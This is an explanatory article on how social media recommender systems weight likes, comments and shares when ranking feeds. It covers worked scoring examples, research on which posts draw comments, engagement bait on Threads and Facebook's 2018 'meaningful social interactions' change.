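# Likes, comments and watch time: how the choice of engagement signal changes what a recommender system shows

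## How a feed turns predicted actions into an order

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and orders them for one person. Social media companies use these systems to build the feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X. Many feeds began as reverse-chronological (newest-first) lists of posts from the accounts a person followed. Most large platforms have since switched to ranking by predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter (now X) did so in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop of platform staff and academics.

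An engagement signal is a recorded action by a user on a post, such as a like, a comment, a share, a click or a period of viewing. Predicted engagement is a model's estimate of how likely a user is to take a given action on a given post. A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement has to decide how much each action counts. A feed that gives the most weight to likes can open with different posts from one that gives the most weight to comments, even for the same person at the same moment. Whether this difference also affects how satisfied people are, or what they think of their political opponents, is a question that needs its own evidence.

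The order matters because few people scroll to the bottom of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, cites this figure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

### From thousands of posts to one list

The system first gathers candidates, which are recent posts from followed accounts and, increasingly, posts from strangers that might suit the user. There are too many for a large model to score while the user waits, so a model that needs less computation narrows them down. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes a small neural network at LinkedIn that scores tens of thousands of candidates per request, with a target of finishing 99% of requests within 120 milliseconds. A few hundred posts typically reach the main ranking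 stage.

Next, a much larger model, trained on records of what people saw and what they then did, estimates the probability of each action on each surviving post. Its inputs include how often the viewer has responded to this poster before, how other people have responded to the post, and the post's text or picture. The code that X released in January 2026 covers fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting, blocking and reporting the author, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

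The third step turns these probabilities into one number. Dean Eckles, who studies social media at MIT, wrote the rule out for a US Senate subcommittee (Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*). In words, with P(like) for the predicted probability of a like, it runs:

score = (weight of a like × P(like)) + (weight of a comment × P(comment)) + … + (weight of hiding × P(hide))

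The system multiplies each prediction by a number called a weight, then adds the results to get a score. Unwelcome actions, such as hiding a post or unfollowing its author, have negative weights, so they lower the score. In *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues give the same weighted sum for Instagram's feed, but say that the live version also multiplies some groups of terms together.

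Scoring posts individually is a simplification, and Eckles explains why platforms accept it. Companies care about users' behaviour over time, such as the fraction of days on which they log in. Optimising that directly would require comparing whole rankings, and just 100 posts can be ordered in more than 10<sup>156</sup> ways. Scoring each post separately and sorting by score takes a fraction of a second.

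The weighted sum is the core of the system, but platforms apply filters and adjustments as a last step. Ranking by scores alone would give someone who often responds to one friend a feed full of that friend's posts, so platforms have rules that space out posts by the same person or on the same topic. They also push down posts that a classifier marks as probable spam or hate speech, and some add points for freshness. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking function often has hundreds of such extra terms.

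### Two posts and one weight

Suppose either of two posts could go at the top of someone's feed, with invented numbers for the model's predictions. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment. Post B is a political provocation, with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment.

If only likes count, A ranks first, with a score of 0.10 to B's 0.03. If a comment is worth 15 likes, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.005 = 0.175 and B scores 0.03 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.33, so the provocation ranks first. The posts, the user and the prediction model are unchanged, and the user is still more than three times as likely to like the photo.

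| A comment is worth | Score of A (photo) | Score of B (provocation) | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 likes | 0.100 | 0.030 | A |
| 1 like | 0.105 | 0.050 | A |
| 4 likes | 0.120 | 0.110 | A |
| 5 likes | 0.125 | 0.130 | B |
| 15 likes | 0.175 | 0.330 | B |

A leads by 0.07 on likes and trails by 0.015 on comments, so the two scores are equal when a comment is worth 0.07 / 0.015, or about 4.7 likes, and the order flips above that. Raising the weight on comments further doesn't change the order of this pair, but it continues to flip other pairs in which the better-liked post has a bigger lead in likes or a smaller deficit in comments.

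### Rare actions need large weights

Even with a weight of 15, comments have less than fifteen times the influence of likes, because people comment on posts much less often than they like them. The base rate of an action, which is how often it occurs across all posts shown, is tiny for most actions. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages at all with a recommended post at below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

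Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the average post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a comment. If both have a weight of 1, comments add about a seventeenth as much to the average score as likes do, so the feed in practice ranks posts by likes. If the weight on comments is raised to 15, they add an average of 0.045, close to the 0.05 from likes.

Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each action would contribute a near-equal amount to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics, according to a passage of their documentation reproduced on the web page *Engagement Weight Calculator*. So readers can't tell from a published weight alone how much of it corrects for an action's rarity and how much reflects a preference for that action.

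Two signals with equal average contributions can still influence the order unequally, because influence depends on how much the weighted prediction differs from post to post. If every candidate had the same chance of drawing a comment, the comment term would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged, whatever its weight. Between the photo and the provocation, the like term differs by 0.07 and the comment term, at a weight of 15, differs by 0.225. Comments therefore have a bit over three times as much influence as likes on which of the two posts ranks higher.

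Base rates also differ between people. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram, the predicted probability of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. For someone who likes nearly everything, the like term is large for every candidate post. To correct for this, the researchers keep the ordinary prediction and add a second term, with its own weight, for how far the prediction exceeds a baseline, such as the viewer's usual rate of liking.

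A score also doesn't measure how many people will see a post. In a Knight First Amendment Institute post on Twitter's code, Narayanan warns that doubling a tweet's score doesn't necessarily double its reach. The higher score changes who sees the tweet, and their responses affect later predictions, so its final reach can be well below or well above double.

### Who chooses the weights

The prediction model learns its probabilities from data, but people choose the weights outside the model as a product decision. How many likes a comment is worth depends on what the company wants the feed to do, so more data can't determine it. In *ReAlign*, a design for ranking systems from the personal finance company Intuit Credit Karma, Yan and Li (2026) call each of these weights a "manually specified business importance weight" and keep it separate from the weights their model learns in training. Twitter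 stored its weights separately from its code because staff changed them so often. On Instagram, engineers can add a new term to the formula by changing a configuration, and can ship or undo the change within hours.

Eckles told the senators that managers sometimes pick weights on judgement alone, but often run A/B tests, which assign users at random to different weights and compare the results. Instagram has automated much of this with Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure in which software tries settings on live traffic and uses the outcomes to choose the next settings to try. People still choose the handful of metrics that the search is meant to improve.

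A weight's effect on whether people are still using the app in a year is small and slow to appear, and Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate it. To detect it, experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Past usage data give more precise estimates, but these are biased because users who comment a lot differ from other users in many other ways.

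One rule of thumb came from the workshop's participants, who thought that actions requiring effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, are better signs that a user will come back than actions requiring neither. That is one good reason to weight comments heavily. In 2018 Facebook counted a long comment as thirty likes, and X has also weighted replies heavily, so the 15 in the worked example is not unusually high. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) gives a more careful set of criteria: how reliably an action shows that the user values the post, how hard it is for posters to manipulate, and how accurately a model can predict it. If many comments are complaints, a comment may be a less reliable sign than a like that the user values the post.

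A company can also avoid weighting likes, comments and shares separately by grouping them into one prediction. LinkedIn's early-stage model makes just three predictions, for clicks, long viewing and "contributions", which LinkedIn's engineers define as likes, comments or shares (*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026)). Comments therefore have no weight of their own that LinkedIn could raise.

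### Why platforms rank by engagement at all

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something important that nobody can measure directly. Predicted engagement is a proxy for the value a user gets from a post and, for the company, the chance that the user will come back.

A platform's commercial goal is retention, the share of users who return over weeks or months, which companies track through figures such as daily active users. Tom Cunningham, a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, a body for people who work on the safety of online platforms, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but a company's leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention. Companies rank by engagement because they can measure it immediately for every post, whereas changes in retention appear months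 later and cannot be credited to any single post. The charge that a platform "maximises engagement" is therefore vague, because it might refer to the company's overall goal, the test a team uses to decide whether to launch a change, or only the terms in the formula.

Cunningham says experiments consistently show that ranking by engagement raises retention, and several platforms at the 2024 workshop reported the same from tests that kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. The public figures are more limited, and mostly measure how much people use a platform, not whether they return. When Facebook tried a semi-chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds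 also contained many other terms and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. Ranked feeds, as companies actually build them, very probably keep people coming back, and predicted engagement is the largest ingredient.

Giving an action more weight in the ranking formula can make it much more common while barely changing retention. Chen and colleagues compared Instagram feeds with and without two terms for sharing a post outside the app. With both terms in the formula, these shares rose by 59%, while sessions, the number of separate visits, rose by 0.09%. Sessions were their best stand-in for daily active users, and at Instagram's size even that small gain is worth having.

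Cunningham's other main observation is that the posts with the highest predicted engagement are often bad ones, such as clickbait, spam, scams and misinformation. People click because a headline appeals to them, before they can tell whether the post will disappoint them. In 2019 an analyst at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Such correlations can mislead when they come only from posts that people saw. Feeds never show posts that are both dull and low quality, so the low-quality posts people see are the engaging ones, even if engagement and quality are unrelated across all posts. The workshop's participants knew about this bias and still thought the negative relation was real, and strongest for politics and health.

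Low-quality content seems to drive users away from a platform eventually. Facebook removed several quality terms from the formula for a random group of users, mainly those that penalized clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. Engagement and quality can therefore both help retention even when they conflict, so a company that only wants to keep its users has reason to include both in the score.

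Nudity, hate speech and partisan speech, which Cunningham calls sensitive content, also draw high engagement, but by his account they tend to *raise* retention, and users are often fairly positive about such posts when platforms ask. He is generalising from company experiments that outsiders mostly can't check. If he is right, platforms demote this material mainly because it causes trouble with advertisers, regulators, the press and their own staff, and a company that looked only at retention might well leave a provocative post ranked above a holiday photo.

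## Which posts draw likes and which draw comments

The worked example used invented numbers for the photo and the provocation. If real posts all drew likes and comments in the same proportion, the weights would hardly matter, because any mixture of the two signals would produce the same order. How the weights change a real feed therefore depends on how much the ratio of comments to likes varies between posts, and on whether the posts that draw extra comments are the hostile ones.

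Posts that draw more likes mostly draw more comments too. In *Signals in the Noise*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.80 between likes and comments across 642,108 English-language tweets from 2018. Some of this correlation must come from audience size, since accounts with more followers get more of both. Audience size matters much less when predicting how a single viewer will respond, so likes and comments are probably less closely correlated within a feed than these totals suggest.

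### Tweets with more comments than expected

To study the differences, Yu and colleagues first had to remove the effect of overall popularity. They used quantile regression, a statistical method, to estimate the number of comments that nine in ten tweets with a given number of likes and retweets (Twitter's term for shares) would not exceed. They then divided each tweet's actual comments by this estimate to get what they call the "unexpectedness quotient". A tweet with 600 comments and an estimate of 200 has a quotient of 3. They did the same for likes and for retweets, and then looked at which topics and styles went with high quotients, controlling for the author's followers, verified status and appearances on public lists.

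Their examples of tweets with unusually many likes or comments, which they paraphrased to protect the authors' privacy, include these:

| Tweet | Likes | Retweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a family trip to Campania, Italy | 814 | 6 | 2 |
| Photo of a scarf and carpets bought in Delhi | 413 | 5 | 2 |
| Request for a six-word story about a picture of a frog | 923 | 205 | 1,150 |
| Request to choose the author's next profile picture | 625 | 105 | 1,422 |
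| Question about what to tell children who fear being shot at school | 142 | 51 | 722 |

The family photo has 407 likes for every comment, while the question about school shootings has about five comments for every like. If anything, the worked example understated how much the ratio of likes to comments varies between posts.

Across the whole sample, tweets about art drew more likes than expected, and tweets about news, politics and business drew more retweets and comments. Celebrities and films attracted extra likes and retweets, and sports and games attracted extra likes and comments. A feed that gave more weight to comments and less to likes should therefore show more posts about news, politics and business, and fewer about art and celebrities.

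Tone mattered much less than topic. Opinionated tweets drew extra likes and factual ones extra retweets, but both qualities were at most marginally related to comments. Positively worded tweets tended to get extra likes and, among tweets with at least ten responses of one kind, extra comments too. Longer tweets also tended to get more comments. These results give little support to the idea that people mainly comment on things that make them angry, and three of the five tweets the researchers chose as examples of high comment counts simply asked for replies.

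These are correlations, and the topics, styles and author traits together explain less than a quarter of the variation in the quotients. The sample includes only tweets with at least one like, one retweet and one comment, so it leaves out the clearest cases, such as a photo with fifty likes and no comments. Twitter was also already ranking many users' feeds in 2018, so the counts partly reflect which tweets the system showed.

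### Political opponents

A topic like "politics" covers both a notice about a polling station and an attack on the other party. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied this difference in 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. In each post, they counted words such as "liberal", "Republican" or a politician's name that referred to the poster's own political side (the in-group) or the opposing side (the out-group).

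Each additional out-group word was associated with about 67% more shares, and each negative emotion word with only about 14% more. In-group words made no reliable difference to shares. On Facebook, people can react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". Out-group words there strongly predicted comments and "haha" and "angry" reactions, and each one was associated with roughly twice as many "angry" reactions. In-group words predicted "love" reactions.

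Political posts about opponents drew extra comments, at least in the United States in those years. But the method counts mentions and doesn't distinguish hostile ones from others. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets, for example, only announced that President Trump had been impeached. The researchers also had no data on who was responding, so the comments could have come from supporters joining in or from opponents objecting.

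The pattern also depends on events. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) found that engagement on Ukrainian news pages was generally more closely tied to mentions of the out-group than to emotional language, until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 changed this. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that in the United States in 2024, hostility to the other party was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement with partisan accounts. Expressions of solidarity with one's own party became much more predictive just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July, and again after Joe Biden ended his campaign.

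### Bad news and toxic posts

Negative posts do not always draw more comments. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) compared news posts in six countries and found that negative ones drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than others, with no significant difference in shares. For political news, the figures were 17% and 18%. Because reactions and comments fell by nearly the same proportion, giving comments more weight would not have helped the negative posts.

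This is compatible with the American results. Rathje and colleagues found that naming an opponent mattered far more than using negative words, and a report of a flood is negative but names no opponent. The extra comments may come from conflict between groups and not from bad news itself.

In *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021) collected 85,389 tweets from April 2020 and the direct replies they received within 48 hours. They scored every tweet with Perspective, Google's software for detecting toxic (rude or hateful) language. About 23% of the conversations contained at least one toxic tweet. Those conversations averaged 5.19 tweets, including the original, compared with 2.37 for conversations without a toxic tweet.

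Longer threads could contain more toxicity simply because they have more replies. As the researchers acknowledge, a thread with a hundred replies has many more chances to contain a toxic one than a thread with a single reply, which weakens the evidence that toxicity brings replies. The median conversation was two tweets long in both groups, and a small number of huge threads account for much of the gap in the averages.

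The researchers also found that among conversations with some toxicity, those with a higher *share* of toxic tweets were shorter. They suggest that heavy toxicity puts people off joining in. The pattern could equally be arithmetic, because one toxic tweet makes up half of a two-tweet conversation and 1% of a hundred-tweet one. The data also can't show whether a toxic tweet is more likely than a polite one to get any reply, because the researchers removed tweets without replies, so the study leaves open whether toxic posts draw more comments.

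### What a comment can mean

A like mostly signals approval. Writing a comment takes effort, which suggests that the person cared about the post, but they may be agreeing, answering a question, offering help, making a joke or attacking the author. X users, for instance, tend to reply to posts that clash with their own values. A system that only counts comments would treat a post where people help a stranger choose a profile picture much the same as one where they tell a stranger off, if both drew the same number of comments.

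A comment's length doesn't show whether it is supportive or critical, because a long comment can be a message of condolence or a tirade. Tone is only a partial guide. In the conversations Salehabadi and colleagues studied, three-quarters of the replies that came next after the first toxic tweet were non-toxic. Some of these non-toxic replies may have endorsed the toxic tweet, and others may have objected to it.

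Likes are less ambiguous because they show approval, but people can approve of an insult. Rathje and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians' Facebook posts expressing "indignant disagreement" received more likes and shares. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) warn that likes and upvotes can promote toxic comments, and they tested whether also showing a language model's rating of constructiveness would help. Participants who saw only popularity scores picked the comment the model judged more constructive 50.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who also saw its rating. The experiment measured how scores influence readers, not how often toxic comments earn likes, but it suggests that popularity is a poor guide to constructiveness.

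A feed ranked by likes would still contain attacks on political opponents, mainly those the viewer would enjoy. It would differ from a feed ranked by comments in how it treats posts the viewer would hate. People who object to a post can comment on it but have no reason to like it, so their objections raise its score only when comments count. This difference comes from what each signal can express rather than how much effort it takes. Facebook's "angry" reaction, for example, takes about as little effort as a like but can express the same objection as a furious comment.

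### Comments on Reddit's front page

Because comments are so ambiguous, a feed that rewards them might favour posts with hostile threads. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, tested this on r/popular, a feed of currently active posts from across Reddit. It suits outside researchers because every user sees the posts in the same order. They recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random 10,000 of the posts that appeared.

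A post with twice as many comments in the previous ten minutes had 19% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and 28% higher odds of still being in the top 10. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers also compared posts that were similar in age, position, title and past activity but differed in recent comments. More than 11 comments in ten minutes raised the odds of moving up by about 11% and lowered the odds of moving down by about 12%.

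The researchers then did the same for "undesired" comments, meaning those that a classifier rated as toxic or that someone, presumably a moderator, had removed. A higher share of these had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down, or on whether it stayed in the top 25 or top 50. But when at least 31% of recent comments were undesired, the odds of a post staying in the top 10 were about 13% higher. There were also small positive correlations in the unmatched data. The researchers say these don't rule out deliberate promotion of hostile threads, though the correlations are weak evidence for it.

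This result concerns only the *share* of hostile comments among posts with similar levels of activity. It suggests that r/popular mostly ranks a hostile thread like a friendly thread of the same size. A post that gets twice as many comments because it is provocative would still benefit from the extra comments. Moving up at least one place also increased the rate of new comments by 8%, so an early burst of argument can raise a post's rank and bring in more comments. Undesired comments rose by about the same percentage as comments overall, so prominence brought more hostility in total without making the threads more hostile on average.

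### Engagement bait on Threads

People who post can also learn what draws comments and produce more of it. Posts written mainly to get a response are usually called engagement bait, and those meant to get angry responses are called ragebait. In 2024 both became a common complaint on Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, tried posting ragebait there and found that posts that drew angry comments often did very well. One, about refusing to feed children who come over to play, got more than a million views and 5,000 replies, according to Engadget's *Meta is working to fix Threads' engagement bait problem*.

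Adam Mosseri, who heads Instagram and oversees Threads, admitted in October 2024 that the company had "seen an increase in engagement-bait" and was trying to control it. When a user showed him a post designed to trigger angry comments, he answered that "not all comments or replies are good". According to MediaPost's *Threads Has An 'Engagement-Bait' Problem*, he distinguished replies that deserve wider reach from replies to bait.

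Engadget inferred that Threads had given replies too much weight, but he didn't say so. A Meta spokesperson had already told Business Insider that replies were one of many signals and "not the most important one", in a statement quoted by Pixel Envy's *Engagement Bait on Threads*. Meta's public description of the feed, *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, lists recent activity among a post's replies, and among the replies to those replies, as an input to its predictions. Being listed doesn't show how much an input affects the order of posts, so Engadget's inference is plausible but unproven.

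After the US election that November, Mosseri announced that Threads would show people more posts from accounts they follow and fewer recommended posts from strangers, Social Media Today reported. Such a change can keep strangers' reply bait out of someone's feed without the system having to determine which replies are good.

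## Facebook in 2018: long comments worth thirty likes

In 2018, Facebook began rebuilding its main feed around interactions between users, especially comments. This is the best-documented case of its kind because Frances Haugen, a product manager who became a whistleblower, gave US regulators and Congress a large collection of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal reported on the change in September 2021, and a group of 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies of the documents soon afterwards.

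Outsiders therefore know the company's reasoning mainly through journalists' accounts of its memos, and the record is incomplete. Gizmodo published parts two, four and five of a series of notes on the new metric but withheld parts one and three as sensitive, according to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin.

### Falling interaction in 2017

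*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal memos that comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. So did "original broadcast" posts, Facebook's term for what people write or photograph themselves, such as news of a dog's death. These posts had been declining for years despite the company's efforts to stop it. Employees feared that users might eventually leave Facebook. A data scientist said in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they eventually suspected video and other professional content, which people tend to watch without responding.

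Facebook had earlier tried to reward viewing that involved no likes, comments or shares. In 2015, *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, by Wang and Zhuo, reported that people often found a post meaningful without wanting to like, comment on or share it. The feed would now treat turning on a video's sound or switching it to full screen as a sign of interest. Two years later, the company chose visible interaction as its measure of what was meaningful. Nobody had refuted the earlier finding, but the new metric gave no points for a post that someone enjoyed without visibly interacting with it.

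The feed's managers adopted "meaningful interactions" as their goal in November 2017 and wanted to launch early in the new year. In an internal note dated 21 December, which CNN obtained, employees asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide, in little over a month, how much a like should count relative to a comment. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they went about it.

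They first surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about *who* interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The team also looked at experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. From these they estimated how many additional original posts a person would write after getting each kind of feedback. The weight on comments therefore partly reflected how much a comment encouraged the author to post again. That makes sense for a company worried about people no longer posting, but less sense when the author is a newspaper or a political party, which will go on posting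 anyway. The effect on the author also doesn't show whether other people scrolling past were glad to see the post.

### Thirty points for five different words

Facebook called the new metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It added up the interactions between users, with a set number of points for each. The version for the first half of 2018 had these values, shown here with two of the discounts that Facebook could apply when the people involved were not close:

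| Interaction | Points | Members of the same group (× 0.5) | Strangers (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

The 15 points for an ordinary comment come from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of The Washington Post's reporting, which gives comments 15 to 30 points depending on length. The other values come from Metz. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points for likes, reactions, reshares and significant comments, but 30 for an RSVP.

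Facebook had no quick way to judge whether a conversation meant something to the people in it, so it counted words. A comment was significant if it had at least five "unique tokens", which are roughly words, with repeats counted once. "You people are all idiots" qualifies, while "So happy for you" has only four. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video.

Even a single-character comment seems to have earned points at first. According to Metz, employees announced the exclusion of such comments in September 2020, as part of changes planned for around 1 October, although *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists it beside the January 2018 weights.

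The discounts reflected the survey's main finding, that people care most about who is interacting with them. Even with the discounts, a long comment was worth 30 likes from the same person, whether that person was a friend or a stranger. If a close friend's like counted in full, a stranger's long comment was worth nine of those likes.

The discounts could still change the order of the feed, though. If the points served directly as ranking weights and every predicted comment were a long one, the friend's holiday photo from the earlier worked example would score 0.10 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.25, and the political provocation would score 0.03 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.63. If the provocation came from a stranger, multiplying its score by 0.3 would reduce it to about 0.19, and the photo would rank first despite the heavy weight on comments.

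If a friend reshared the provocation and Facebook treated a comment on the reshare as an interaction with the friend, the discount would disappear and the provocation would easily rank higher. Shaw, in an economics paper that uses the update as a natural experiment, says the update gave priority to reshares from people socially and ideologically close to the user. Reshares could therefore bring public arguments into a feed meant for friends, which makes the weight on comments hard to study on its own.

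Facebook first used the points to measure whether its feed was producing more interaction, and then ranked posts to raise the total. The live formula had other inputs, including "downstream MSI", which raised a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher because of a predicted argument among people whom neither the viewer nor the author had met.

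### What Facebook told users and what it told staff

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, promised more posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments". His announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, gave the examples of a friend seeking advice or travel recommendations, and a news article or video that prompts a lot of discussion. Posts by friends and family would take priority over public content. Pages, the accounts that businesses, publishers and public figures use, would lose reach, especially if people rarely reacted to or commented on their posts.

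Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively consuming media on Facebook was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He presented the change as a sacrifice and expected both time spent and "some measures of engagement" to go down.

Facebook made the change to reverse a decline in comments and other engagement and to get people writing original posts again, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave a commercial reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

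The two explanations are compatible, since a company can believe that conversation is good for its users and also need more of it. But the public explanation left out that Facebook was trying to increase the actions it had decided to call meaningful. Zuckerberg could truthfully predict that people would spend less time on the site even though his staff were counting on them to comment more.

Mosseri had also said that goading people into commenting was "not a meaningful interaction", and that Facebook would continue to demote posts that did it. Yet the documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments in the MSI metric. So for some time the company's measure of success included the kind of comments it had publicly said were not meaningful, even while other parts of the system demoted some of the posts that attracted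 them.

### More interaction, and complaints about quality

Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the "free fall" in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. In a November 2019 research note, employees looked back on 2018 and judged MSI "beneficial for most metrics", including social interactions, daily users and revenue.

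Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz lists the time users spent looking at their News Feeds among the measures that improved. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, or if the figures cover different months. Company tests are better evidence about usage than anything an outsider could collect, though Facebook tested its changes to the treatment of comments, reshares and friends together.

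The gains didn't reach every country, and they didn't last. By April 2018 Facebook had found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that improving the ranking of public content would work better. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, told Metz that the idea of Facebook as a place for friends never fitted some countries, such as Myanmar, where people used it more as a news service.

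Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Some of the change still seems to have been welcome, since people found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and it was more trustworthy. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from emphasizing comments and reshares outweighed the benefit of emphasizing friends.

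That is plausible, but surveys taken after a launch can't establish it. Users may have been unhappy about losing publishers' posts, or about a feed that looked different. Facebook also had very bad press that year, which may have affected how people rated its product. To show that the weight on comments was to blame, the company would have had to keep the preference for friends and change only that weight.

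### BuzzFeed's complaint

The best-known complaint came from Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, who emailed a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018. His example was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to get attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that MSI ranking wasn't rewarding meaningful interactions.

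Even with the 2018 points, this post's success is hard to attribute to comments. Before any discounts, its 16,000 comments would have been worth between 240,000 points, if all were short, and 480,000, if all were long. Its 13,000 shares would have been worth between 65,000 points, if nobody added text, and 390,000, if everyone added substantial text. Comments could therefore have supplied from 38% to 88% of the combined total. The feed also ranked posts by what it expected each viewer to do. And people might have shared this one under the old weights too.

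Peretti had a commercial interest in this. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the measurement company Comscore. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, lost 46% over the same period and ABC News 12%, so publishing divisive content didn't protect every publisher. Facebook had announced that it would show fewer publishers' posts, and these losses are mostly evidence of that decision. We can't tell from them which of the remaining posts did best.

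Facebook's staff took the email seriously enough to test part of it. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains that the researcher checked. The researcher pointed out that this gave publishers a financial reason to provoke people.

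However, the analysis covered clicks on posts people had already seen and had no comparison with 2017. A headline that annoys people can attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking rule. Large weights on comments would increase the reward for such a headline because more people would see the post, but the memo, as Metz describes it, does not measure this additional effect.

Other data scientists at the company went further and wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". They blamed the system's heavy weighting of reshared material more than any other part of it. Researchers noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts whose viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original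 poster. In early tests, reducing the downstream term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content.

Those tests are more informative than the complaints because they changed an identifiable part of the formula and measured the result. But the downstream term combined predicted comments with predicted shares, and the tests measured false content rather than anger. They are fairly good evidence against rewarding long chains of reshares, but much weaker evidence about a feed that rewards comments between friends.

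### Political parties in Europe

A Facebook team travelled around the European Union before the European Parliament elections of 2019 and heard similar complaints from politicians. In its report that April, the team wrote that several parties believed the change had altered politics "for the worse". The parties said that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had dropped dramatically, and that they now published far more negative material to make up for it. The social media managers of one Polish party estimated that the algorithm had led them to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

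Political parties in Spain had learnt that "harsh attacks on their opponents" got the most engagement. They told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers much the same.

These reports are valuable because they come from the people who responded to the incentive, and comment counts can't show why a party changed its strategy. But a party accused of running a nasty campaign has an obvious motive to blame Facebook. The parties also didn't know the formula, so they couldn't tell whether comments, reactions or reshares had changed their reach. According to Metz, they mainly blamed the emphasis on resharing.

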